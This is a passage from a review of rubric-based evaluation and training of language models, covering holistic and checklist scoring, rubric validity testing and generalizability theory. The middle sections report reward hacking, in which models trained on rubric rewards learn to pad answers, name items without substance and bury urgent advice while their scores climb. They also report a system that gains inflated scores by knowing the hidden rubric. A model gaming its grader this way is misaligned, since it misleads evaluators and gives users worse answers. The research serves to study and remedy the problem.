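The short lists did better on every measure, although the gain in reliability across cases was small. Dropping items normally makes a test less consistent, so the rise from 0.80 to 0.92 suggests that many of the dropped items added mostly noise. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that thoroughness items performed without thinking don't reflect clinical reasoning and are a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

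The relevance ratings of the items on the two lists didn't differ significantly. Asking experts whether each item is relevant, as many developers of language-model rubrics do, might therefore not have identified the items worth keeping. Asking what decision each item would affect might have worked better.

For the burn question, a comparable item might be one that helps the reader decide whether to stay at home or see a doctor. But a completeness rubric can't consist only of such items. Nearly every answer will mention cool water, so that item may barely distinguish between systems, yet an answer without it would be terrible. The medical students had to show they could reason towards a diagnosis, whereas someone with a burned hand needs all the essential instructions, including the obvious ones.

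### Analytic and holistic scoring by language models

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared the two methods with language models as judges. They used school essays and a set of model responses to detailed instructions, both of which people had already scored holistically and analytically. Two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, then scored them in the same ways, and the researchers used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the human and model scores.

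For the responses to instructions, the holistic rubric asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and the analytic one asked a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the response had done what it should. This was the agreement between people and each model:

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic rubric | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Holistic rubric with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
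| All the yes-or-no questions together | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Each yes-or-no question separately | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Each question separately, with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

The holistic rubric produced higher agreement than any version of the checklist, but this comparison is rough because yes-or-no answers produce more ties than five-point ratings, and ties affect tau. The comparison between asking the same questions one at a time and all together is more reliable. Asking them one at a time nearly tripled agreement for both models. When the models got all the questions together, they tended to answer "yes" to everything.

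Huynh and colleagues suggest that the checklist did badly partly because the simple share of "yes" answers ignores how much each item matters. This may have contributed, but asking the questions separately removed most of the gap without changing the weights. An evaluator who found low agreement with a checklist might blame the list when the problem was how it was presented to the judge.

On the essays, neither method was consistently better. The first essay task had a complicated holistic rubric, and GPT-4o agreed with people better on most of the separate criteria (0.39 to 0.46) than on the overall score (0.44). On the other two tasks, which had simpler holistic rubrics, the overall score usually did better. Splitting a judgement into parts seems to help most when the original instruction requires the judge to consider too many things at once. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on every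 criterion of the first task, to between 0.47 and 0.55, when it was given context and three examples and asked about each criterion separately.

The study also partly tests Sadler's claim that the two methods give different results. Tau between people's holistic and analytic scores for the essays was only 0.59 to 0.68. Much of this disagreement could be due to the design, because the two scores came from different datasets with different criteria. One rubric excluded spelling and other conventions, which the other gave marks for. For the responses to instructions, however, the same three experts applied both rubrics, which were meant to measure the same thing, and tau was still only a little above 0.5. Adding up the parts and judging the whole can put the same responses in different orders, as Sadler predicted, but the data don't show which order is better.

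GPT-4o's holistic and analytic scores for the essays agreed more closely, with a tau of at least 0.75. A single model is more consistent than different groups of people. A general impression of each essay may also have influenced the model's score on every criterion. If so, the separate scores would be less independent than they appear.

### What transfers to grading models

Some lessons from examinations apply directly to evaluating models. A score from one question is weak evidence about a candidate or a model, however it is scored. Judges do better with graded examples, and a short list of items that affect decisions can be better than a long one. The practical case for holistic scoring has also weakened. Readers in 1963 had no time for detailed checklists, but a model can consider fifteen criteria separately without getting tired, though this takes more computing time.

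Pooling judges helps less with models than with people. The four teachers in Devon each had their own habits when marking an essay. Models tend to resemble one another more than experts do, so averaging four of them may keep a bias they all share.

The success of global ratings in clinical examinations may not transfer to models either. The best results came from experts who had watched the candidate, and a model's overall rating isn't necessarily comparable to theirs. On legal questions, for example, DeCE's combined score for precision and recall matched experts' judgements much more closely than a model's single overall rating did. A checklist lets a less expert judge use some of its author's knowledge, which is why actors can mark medical students. A judge that knows the subject as well as the author gains less from it. The advantage of checklists could therefore shrink as models improve,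 at least in subjects where an overall judgement is easy to check against experts.

The biggest difference between examinations and chatbot evaluation is that examinations have a syllabus. Candidates have studied it, examiners know what the course covered, and the marks beside a question suggest roughly how much to write. When a team leader tells an examiner that an answer is too thin, both can refer to this shared background. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug hasn't agreed to any syllabus, and may want one number or a full explanation. Evaluators could train judges until they agreed on what the answer should contain, but the judges would be agreeing on their own idea of what the person wanted.

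Examiners also treat omissions differently because they want to know what a candidate can do. An experienced doctor who skips a routine question may still deserve a high mark if the rest of the interview shows why it was unnecessary. But the reader of an answer can't benefit from knowledge that the writer left out. If an answer about burns doesn't mention removing rings, the reader's finger may swell around one, even if the writer is a burns specialist.

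## What happens when systems are built or trained to satisfy the list

Medical students can game a checklist by asking every standard question, and early essay-marking software could be gamed in a similar way. Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page began developing in the 1960s, predicted teachers' marks from surface features such as essay length. That could work as long as pupils were writing for a teacher, because longer essays tended to be better. But a pupil who knew what the program counted could pad an essay and expect a higher mark.

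Developers now train language models on rubric scores, which gives a model far more practice at satisfying a grader than any student gets. In one experiment described below, a judge scored about 150,000 answers from a small model.

### From rubric to reward

All the training experiments in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's answers with one another. For the burn question, one training step would go like this:

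1. The model writes several answers to the question. Suppose it writes four, including answers A and B.
2. A judge, usually another language model, checks every answer against every criterion.
3. A program combines the verdicts into a score for each answer. A gets 0.6, B gets 0.8, and the other two get 0.6 and 0.4.
4. The program subtracts the group's average, 0.6, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.14. B ends up with about +1.4, the worst answer with −1.4, and the other two with 0.
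5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like B more likely and answers like the worst one less likely.

B's +1.4 applies to the whole answer, so this step also makes the advice to prick the blisters more likely.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2026) compared this kind of training with the simpler method of rewarding a judge's overall rating. A model wrote the rubrics, with instructions to work from a reference answer and label each criterion essential, important, optional or a "pitfall". In relative terms, the best version scored up to 31% higher than the simpler method on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more reassuring, because HealthBench, like the training, scores answers with rubrics.

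Rubric rewards have since spread to tasks with checkable answers. Chen and colleagues describe work in which rubrics penalise faulty mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss.

### How a harmless flaw becomes a target

A flawed rubric can still rank finished systems correctly if the flaw helps them all about equally. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

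score = true quality + bias + noise

If a scoring bias adds 0.1 to each of two systems' scores, it cancels out when someone compares the systems. But training changes a model's answers to raise its total score, which doesn't separate quality from bias. If the bias is easier to increase than quality, the score can rise while quality stays level or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation.

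The bias can come from adding up criteria rather than from the judge, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). Each criterion carries a fixed share of the reward, however hard it is to meet. Recognising an emergency may earn as much as a reminder to drink water, even though it takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks and the reminder takes almost none. A model that gets the emergency wrong can make up the lost reward with easy advice. The incentive was visible in edited answers even before training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

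### Rising scores, worse answers

Three groups of researchers published experiments in 2026 in which a model's rubric score rose during training while another measure of its answers fell.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate benchmark. On HealthBench Hard, the two judges' scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while the training judge's kept climbing to 72%. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. Strictness alone could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the other judge's rose.

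In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either the lenient GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models then checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

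The judge made three kinds of mistakes, each roughly a third of the total. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a multi-part criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or credited text that was merely on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

A better judge therefore removes much of the problem, but it can't correct a list that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the untrained medical model with the version that GPT-OSS-120B had trained. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

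| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

By these ratings, training made the answers more complete but worse in every other respect. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. These results are roughly what one would expect, because the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out.

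The 78.4% is probably somewhat inflated. When judging without the rubric, the models had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it disadvantages the trained model's long answers.

*Scoring Higher* compares two lists of criteria from HealthBench. After rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score on the conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the consensus criteria, which cover things such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote both lists, so expert authorship doesn't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral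 not be buried in verbose text.

The damage varied by subject. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of medical pairs. In creative and other writing, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time, and the researchers aren't sure why. In science, the judges disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%.

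Training can also make a model's answers more alike. Late in Yang and colleagues' training runs, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. A template like this can satisfy the criterion "well organised" on any question. The entropy of the model's word choices is higher when more alternatives remain likely. It averaged 0.295 over the second half of the science run, compared with 0.347 in a run that used their remedy, described below.

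Model judges made all these overall comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts on individual criteria and found that it agreed with them about as well as experts agreed with each other. This is some evidence that the panel reads a rubric correctly, but much weaker evidence for its preferences between whole answers. Better evidence would come from physicians comparing answers from trained and untrained models blind.

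### A system that knows the list

Showing a model the rubric can raise its score without any training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, the untrained model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 when they put the rubric in its instructions. Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge never raised the score above 0.38 when the model couldn't see the rubric.

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested how much a retrieval system could gain from such information. They built a system called Crucible, which reads the documents it retrieves and writes its own nuggets as question-answer pairs. It then picks sentences that answer the questions and assembles them into a report with citations. An automatic evaluator checks each sentence for the nuggets on the official list and whether its citations support it.

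The experiment needed an official list that no model had helped to write. If a model had drafted the list, as AutoNuggetizer does before people edit it, a system that generates nuggets with a similar model might reproduce much of it without having seen it, leaving no clean baseline for measuring the effect of knowing the list. Dietz and colleagues found only one suitable public collection, from a TREC 2024 pilot. Assessors had read documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi and written 10 to 20 nuggets for each of its 19 report requests, without help from a model.

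When Dietz and colleagues replaced Crucible's nuggets with the official ones, recall rose by 44% to 59%. They then let Crucible also use the evaluator's own prompts to discard sentences that would fail its checks. With both advantages, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on recall and three other measures, including citation support. The prompts alone helped much less. They raised citation support by 18% to 20%, but recall usually fell because the filter could only remove sentences.

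Perfect knowledge of the list is an extreme case, and most systems will have to guess what is on it. Crucible guessed some official nuggets without seeing them, such as how much a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. The inflated scores in *DoGMaTiQ* seem to have come from a less direct advantage of this kind.

Whether the distortion matters depends on what someone wants to claim. The score is still an accurate measure of which official nuggets the report contains, and a report that contains them all may serve its reader better if the assessors chose well. But the score is poor evidence of how the same system would do on a new request, for which it has no list, just as a high mark from a student who saw the exam beforehand is poor evidence of what they know about the rest of the course.

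Dietz and colleagues don't regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements. For one request, they compared an ordinary Crucible report with one that had both advantages, and they couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts. The ordinary report gave a wide range of figures on court cases and settlements, while one team member trusted the other report's citations more. They compared only a single pair of reports and had built the system themselves, so the comparison can't settle the question.

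Their later results give a better idea of what an evaluation loses when systems are built to satisfy it. In one TREC 2025 track, the automatic evaluator gave all their versions with citation filtering between 0.97 and 0.99 for citation support. In another track, human assessors' scores for their methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but an evaluator that gives every version nearly full marks can't help a developer choose between them. Dietz and colleagues recommend running evaluations on platforms that keep the prompts and nuggets hidden from developers.

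### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher* proposes sorting criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. In the burn rubric, cooling the hand and taking off rings could form one group. An answer that left out the water would then get no credit for that group, even if it mentioned the rings. A good sentence about cling film could still make up for the omission by helping to earn credit in another group, because the groups' scores are added together.

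| Training method | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score from a judge reading the list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

A failure clause cancels the credit for a group if the answer does something the clause specifies, such as delaying urgent care. The best grouped version recovered a little over a third of the loss on the consensus criteria but remained far below the untrained model. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score did just as well, which is a point in favour of holistic scoring.

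The answers in the third row were 42% shorter than the ordinary ones but did little better. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this result doesn't completely rule out length as a cause. The second-to-last row is better evidence that length isn't the main cause, since that version's answers averaged 9,800 characters and still scored higher on both lists.

In medicine, a simpler method scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, higher than any of these. The researchers trained the model to imitate a set of good answers, without any rubric reward. In science, however, imitation lowered the 4B model's GPQA-Diamond score by 5.1 points, while ordinary rubric training raised it by 3.6.

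Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each test question a difficulty and a discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones), then estimates the ability that best explains a candidate's whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the criteria are the questions and the model's answers are the candidates, so two answers that meet the same number of criteria can get different rewards.

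On Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points over a plain sum, averaged across four datasets. On two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. The new method's answers were also 11% to 48% shorter, depending on the model, so it got about the same coverage with less text. However, the gains are in rubric scores, and Yazdani and colleagues ran each training condition only once. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a rubric that asks for both thoroughness and brevity.

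### Changing which criteria count

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Because any criterion may be missing, a trick that satisfies only one is rewarded less often. Leaving out half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench Hard and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. The decline was smaller but didn't stop, and the ResearchQA score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Leaving out 60% did slightly worse than leaving out none.

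Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, instead look for criteria that the judge can't apply reliably. For each question, the judge marks 16 answers five times on every criterion. If its verdicts differ between answers but stay the same when it marks one answer again, the criterion is picking up real differences. If the verdicts change from one marking to the next, the apparent differences may be noise. Let φ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. The reliability of an average of K verdicts is then

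reliability = Kφ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)φ)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which also predicts how much adding essay markers improves reliability. With five verdicts, reliability reaches one half when φ is 1/6. The program generally drops a criterion if the estimated probability is below 0.55 that its reliability is at least one half. It always keeps the most heavily weighted criteria, and it keeps others when it has too little evidence to judge them.

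This raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 46.2 under ordinary rubric training to 49.7. Dropping the same proportion of criteria at random lowered it to 43.1. The drop is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings because their random selection changed at every step, so every criterion counted some of the time. Here the selection was fixed for each question, and the model never got credit for meeting the dropped criteria.

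Yin and colleagues also had experts compare answers blind, without scoring them against a rubric. On 100 HealthBench questions, the experts preferred the new method's answer 72 times and the ordinary method's 9 times. On 100 finance and law questions from PRBench, the counts were 79 and 18. This is the strongest evidence for any of these remedies because people judged the whole answers. However, the comparison didn't include the untrained model, so it shows only an improvement over ordinary rubric training.

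In a separate check on PRBench, experts decided whether each criterion should count towards the reward for a particular answer. They rejected between 12.57% and 14.55% of these criterion-answer pairs. Even a well-written criterion may not apply to every answer, so checking the rubric alone would miss some of these cases.

In the same check, the judge GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the experts on 27.8% of items with ordinary rubric training and 4.1% with the new method. This result is harder to accept, because the method dropped only 15.1% of the items. Even if every dropped item had been a disagreement, 12.7% should have remained. The verdicts or the experts' labels must also have differed in some other way, so the blind preferences are a safer guide to how well the method works.

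The program also can't detect points that are missing from the list, such as a warning against pricking blisters.

### New lists and lists by other authors

Missing points require changes to the list. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in a rubric before training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more penalties or updating the rubrics during training, since a model may develop faults nobody could have foreseen, but they didn't test either idea. Meta's experiment with academic writing came close to testing updates, because each new round of rubrics targeted faults that remained after training. But its blind comparison was with the untrained model, so it didn't measure the benefit of the updates. That would require a comparison with a model trained for just as long on the original rubrics.

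Developers can also reserve a rubric written by different people for testing, which can show when to stop training. In the run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising to the end, but the model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450.

However, a held-out rubric can miss the same faults as the training rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, although the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when judging without a rubric. HealthBench gives 76.1% of its weight to things an answer should include, so it too favours a model that has learned to include more. The consensus criteria in *Scoring Higher* did reflect the damage, probably because some of them test whether the reader can find the important advice.

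## How to test whether a completeness rubric is valid

Researchers who publish a rubric usually defend it by showing that a model judge and human experts agree on whether answers meet its criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two other common defences, that training on the rubric improves a model and that its total scores separate answers of known quality. But judges can agree perfectly about an incomplete list, as the burn example showed. Aich and colleagues object that using judges' agreement or training gains as evidence confuses the rubric with the judge. Neither test can detect a rubric that is clear and consistent but measures the wrong thing.

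The review by Bean and colleagues, which covered benchmark articles from 2018 to 2024, found some evidence of construct validity in only about half of them, even though an article could qualify just by using real coding tasks or by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. About a third compared the benchmark with similar ones, with human performance or with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used a model as a judge, so the review provides little evidence about key-point rubrics in particular.

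### Changing the answer

A completeness score should fall when someone deletes an important sentence from an answer, and stay the same when someone only rewords the answer. *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source tool for testing model judges, generates both kinds of edits.

In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu edited answers from HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones. Reversing meanings lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant sentences had much less effect. Often, more than 35% of the sentences had to change before the score fell by 25%.

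Ignoring padding is what a pure completeness score should do, so this is a fault only if people read the score as overall quality.

Deletion is the more revealing edit for testing completeness, but random deletion is hard to interpret. If removing a sentence doesn't change the score, the sentence may have been unimportant, or the rubric may lack the point it made. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to choose what to cut. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, cutting the most important recommendation barely lowered the reward, a clear warning that the reward may not measure completeness.

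Farrow and colleagues ran a version of the test in medicine. They listed 13 types of clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a missing safeguard, and had a model insert one error into an otherwise unchanged answer without reference to the rubric. Clinical reviewers checked 117 of the altered answers and said in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

On all three medical benchmarks, the original and altered answers most often tied. If a tie counts as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the comparisons on HealthBench, where guessing would give 50%. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, the result was little better than guessing. Ties were still the most common result when two other models judged a subset of the HealthBench answers, so the ties probably come more from the rubrics than from the judge. The rubrics detected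 an error mainly when a criterion stated the fact that the error had changed.

A valid completeness score can still produce some of these ties, because an answer that gives the wrong dose still mentions the drug. But they count against using the score as evidence that an answer is safe. The test also covers only the faults its designers thought of, and the errors they insert may differ from those that models make unprompted.

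Evaluators can also edit the criterion instead of the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 HealthBench conversations, replacing each criterion with its opposite. A judge that follows the criteria should then reverse its verdict, but the judge failed to do so for 83.2% of one model's answers and 67.8% of another's. This tests the judge rather than the rubric, but it is worth running first. If the judge's verdicts barely depend on the criteria, its scores can't show whether the criteria are the right ones.

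### What a perfect score leaves out

The traditional way to check a list's content is to ask a panel whether each item is essential. Aich and colleagues use a measure of this kind from 1975, Lawshe's content validity ratio. If n of N experts call an item essential, the ratio is

(n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6. The ratio can expose items that don't belong, but it can't reveal gaps. When Aich and colleagues deliberately deleted criteria from expert-written rubrics, the average ratio of the remaining items held steady. (A human panel that only votes on listed items would have the same limitation as their simulated one.)

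Completeness probing is a way to look for gaps in a rubric. Someone writes an answer that meets every criterion, and an expert who hasn't seen the rubric says what is still missing. For the burn list, the answer might be: "Hold it under running water and take your rings off before the hand swells. Keep ice and butter off it. Cover it loosely with cling film, and see a doctor if it blisters." That answer scores five out of five, but a burns nurse would probably notice that it doesn't say how long to run the water or warn against bursting blisters.

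*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into a program that writes rubrics. One model writes an answer intended to satisfy the whole rubric. A second model, given only the task and that answer, lists what a high-quality answer would still need. A final step turns the relevant omissions into new criteria.

Tkachenko and colleagues measured the effect by ranking the same answers with the program's rubrics and with expert-written ones, then correlating the two rankings. Completeness probing raised the correlation from 0.388 to 0.395 and lengthened the average rubric from 28.3 criteria to 31.0. The preceding step, in which a model looks for defects that the rubric might miss in deliberately poor answers, had raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388.

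A gain of 0.007 could easily be chance. The correlation is also an odd way to judge this step, because the expert's list may have gaps too. If probing finds a point that the expert forgot, adding it makes the two lists less alike, and the correlation may fall. A better test would be to show the new criteria to other experts and count how many they would keep.

The main weakness is that a model stands in for the expert. A model can't identify points outside its knowledge, and models tend to leave out the same things. A model may also find something missing from almost anything, as Dixit and Hosseini's did with HealthBench's rubrics. A count of omissions therefore needs a baseline, such as the number the same reviewer finds in an answer that specialists consider complete. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review and improve the program's rubrics.

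The model that writes the answer can also spoil the test. If it adds the warning about blisters from its own knowledge, the reviewer won't notice that the criteria leave it out, and the gap will remain. The answer should therefore meet the criteria and add nothing else.

### Comparing scores with outside judgement

If a rubric captures what matters, its scores should agree reasonably well with experts' overall opinions of the same answers. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from RAND, includes two comparisons that look similar but test different things.

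The first used 235 school essays, each with an overall mark from 1 to 6 that combined the marks of two or three experts. Five language models marked the essays by applying the experts' rubric as a whole, and again by scoring separate criteria that another model had extracted from it. All five models had a larger average error with the separate criteria. GPT-4o's error rose from 11.9% to 15.5% of the scale, and GPT-4.1's rose from 13.4% to 13.6%.

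The experts gave overall marks, so this comparison is evidence about whether the criteria add up to what experts value. It doesn't show that lists in general do worse, because a model wrote these criteria and a program set their weights using 85 artificial examples.

Three experts with doctorates marked 48 answers to biology questions against lists of 1 to 22 items. If a model's marks agree with theirs, it applied the lists as they did, but the lists could still be wrong. Marking one item at a time reduced the error for the three weaker models, most for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 26.3% to 15.5%), but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

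Overall ratings aren't obviously a better standard than a list. Their main advantage is that raters can notice points the list omits. But raters also respond to length and polish, and they often disagree. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators comparing higher-quality outputs with lower-quality ones preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, and two annotators agreed only 55.3% of the time.

Two annotators agree about as often as one would expect if each judged independently and was right two times in three (0.669² + 0.331² = 0.557). A rubric that often disagrees with one such annotator may well be more accurate than the annotator. If the annotators' mistakes are independent, a majority of five would be right about 79% of the time, so a panel is a much fairer standard for testing the rubric.

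A panel of raters doesn't help if they all have the same bias. If they prefer long answers and the rubric also gives those answers higher scores, the two sets of scores will agree because of length, not completeness. Rubric scores should therefore correlate strongly with independent ratings of completeness (convergent validity) and only weakly with things that should be irrelevant, such as length (discriminant validity).

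Another test is to run the judge without the rubric and see how much its agreement with human verdicts falls. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) did this with 2,000 pairs of search results. The model agreed with human verdicts 68.7% of the time when it scored usefulness directly and 79.3% of the time with a rubric, a gain of 10.6 points. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 points, while removing the weights lowered it by only 0.3, which suggests that effort on that rubric was better spent on the negative criteria than on the weights.

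### A second author

An evaluator can test how much a score depends on who wrote the list by having another expert write one without seeing the original. The same judge then scores the same answers with both lists. The 2003 TREC pilot came close to this, and Gerek and colleagues did it with a model that wrote three rubrics for each coding task.

Tkachenko and colleagues' results can serve as another such test, in which a program wrote the second rubric. For each task, they scored answers from eight models with the program's finished rubric and with the expert's. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.43 over four benchmarks, ranging from 0.39 on consumer questions to 0.52 on finance and law.

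Those correlations are weak for identifying the most complete answer to a single question. They may even be inflated, because on two benchmarks the program also saw an expert's reasoning or example answers. But the eight answers may often have been close in quality, and small differences in scoring can easily change the order of close answers.

Disagreement between two rubrics doesn't show which is worse. For *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three in-house financial analysts compared expert-written and model-written rubrics for 45 queries without knowing which was which. All three preferred the model-written rubrics on the benchmark where the two kinds of rubric agreed least in their scores.

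Agreement between two rubrics can also mislead, because instructors who trained on the same first-aid course may both forget to include blisters, and their scores will match. Someone with a different background, such as a burns nurse, should write the second rubric. Asking another expert to approve a finished list, as *PRBench* did, takes less work but is a much weaker test.

Writing second lists for a sample of the questions is usually enough. TREC assessors needed two and a half hours per topic to write lists from scratch, so 20 questions would take about 50 hours.

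A limited test of a rubric is to delete points from its list and see how the results change. *Robobench* (2025), which tests models' plans for robots, did this on 30 items. Deleting up to 10% of the required steps inflated the scores, and two closely matched models could swap ranks, though the leader stayed first. This test shows how sensitive the results are to missing points, but not whether the original list was missing any.

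### Splitting up the variation

A system's score could change with a different rubric author, judge or set of questions. Evaluators can use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate how much each contributes to the variation in scores. They can then predict whether adding questions, authors or judges would improve reliability the most.

In the cleanest design, several systems answer the same questions, several authors each write a key-point list for every question, and several judges apply every list. Some of the variation in scores comes from real differences in the quality of the systems' answers. Hard questions, demanding authors and strict judges also add variation, but they lower every system's score together. The remaining variation affects some systems more than others and can change their ranking. For example, system-by-author variance arises when one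 author's lists favor a system that gives many warnings and another's favor a system that explains causes.

Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100:

| Source | Variance (invented) |
|---|---|
| Real differences between the systems' answers | 36 |
| System by question | 200 |
| System by author | 9 |
| System by judge | 4 |
| Other system-specific variation, including chance | 300 |

With q questions, a authors and j judges, the error in comparing systems is

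error = 200/q + 9/a + 4/j + 300/(q × a × j)

and the generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is

coefficient = 36 ÷ (36 + error)

| Questions | Authors | Judges | Error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 23.0 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 14.0 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 16.3 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 13.0 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 | 9.0 | 0.80 |

Using ten times as many questions raises the coefficient slightly less than using three authors does, and it takes 500 lists instead of 150. With one author and one judge, the coefficient can't exceed 36/(36 + 9 + 4), or 0.73, however many questions there are, because adding questions doesn't reduce the system-by-author or system-by-judge terms.

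The smallest difference between two systems that an evaluator could reliably detect, calculated from the same figures, is roughly 1.96 × √(2 × error). This is 13 points for the design in the first row and 8 points for the design in the last row.

To report how complete the answers are, and not just which system is ahead, the evaluator also has to count the variation that raises or lowers every system's score together. Suppose this variance is 150 for questions, 25 for authors and 16 for judges. With 50 questions, one author and one judge, it adds 3 + 25 + 16 to the error variance, bringing the total to 67. The typical error in a single score is then √67, or about 8 points, and the one author's strictness accounts for more than a third of the total variance.

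The example assumes that each author writes a list for every question. If a different expert writes each list, the experts' preferences largely average out over many questions. But if one model writes every list in a benchmark, any advantage its lists give a particular system may remain however many questions there are. The submissions that gained from Llama's lists in *DoGMaTiQ* may be an example.

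Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives a real example from testing people. The variance between people was 0.298, but the variance from people doing better on some tasks than others was 0.493. Raters' preferences for particular people contributed almost nothing. Ten tasks with one rater therefore gave a coefficient of 0.82, while five tasks with three raters gave only 0.73, despite using 15 ratings per person instead of 10.

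Model judges can differ from one another much more than those raters did. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 judgements by nine models. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the coefficient for a single judge could not exceed 0.60, however many questions were used. Excluding three judges included mainly as stress tests raised that ceiling to 0.80. Across four sets of questions, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, while the median improvement in a sample of published papers was 0.28.

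Anand used one general rubric throughout, so these figures don't include variation between authors. To measure that variation for a key-point benchmark, an evaluator has to obtain extra lists from different authors.

A high coefficient is evidence only of reliability. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) notes that generalizing to the intended construct takes additional evidence. Adding authors who all forget the blisters would make the scores more stable without making them more valid.

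### Do readers decide better?

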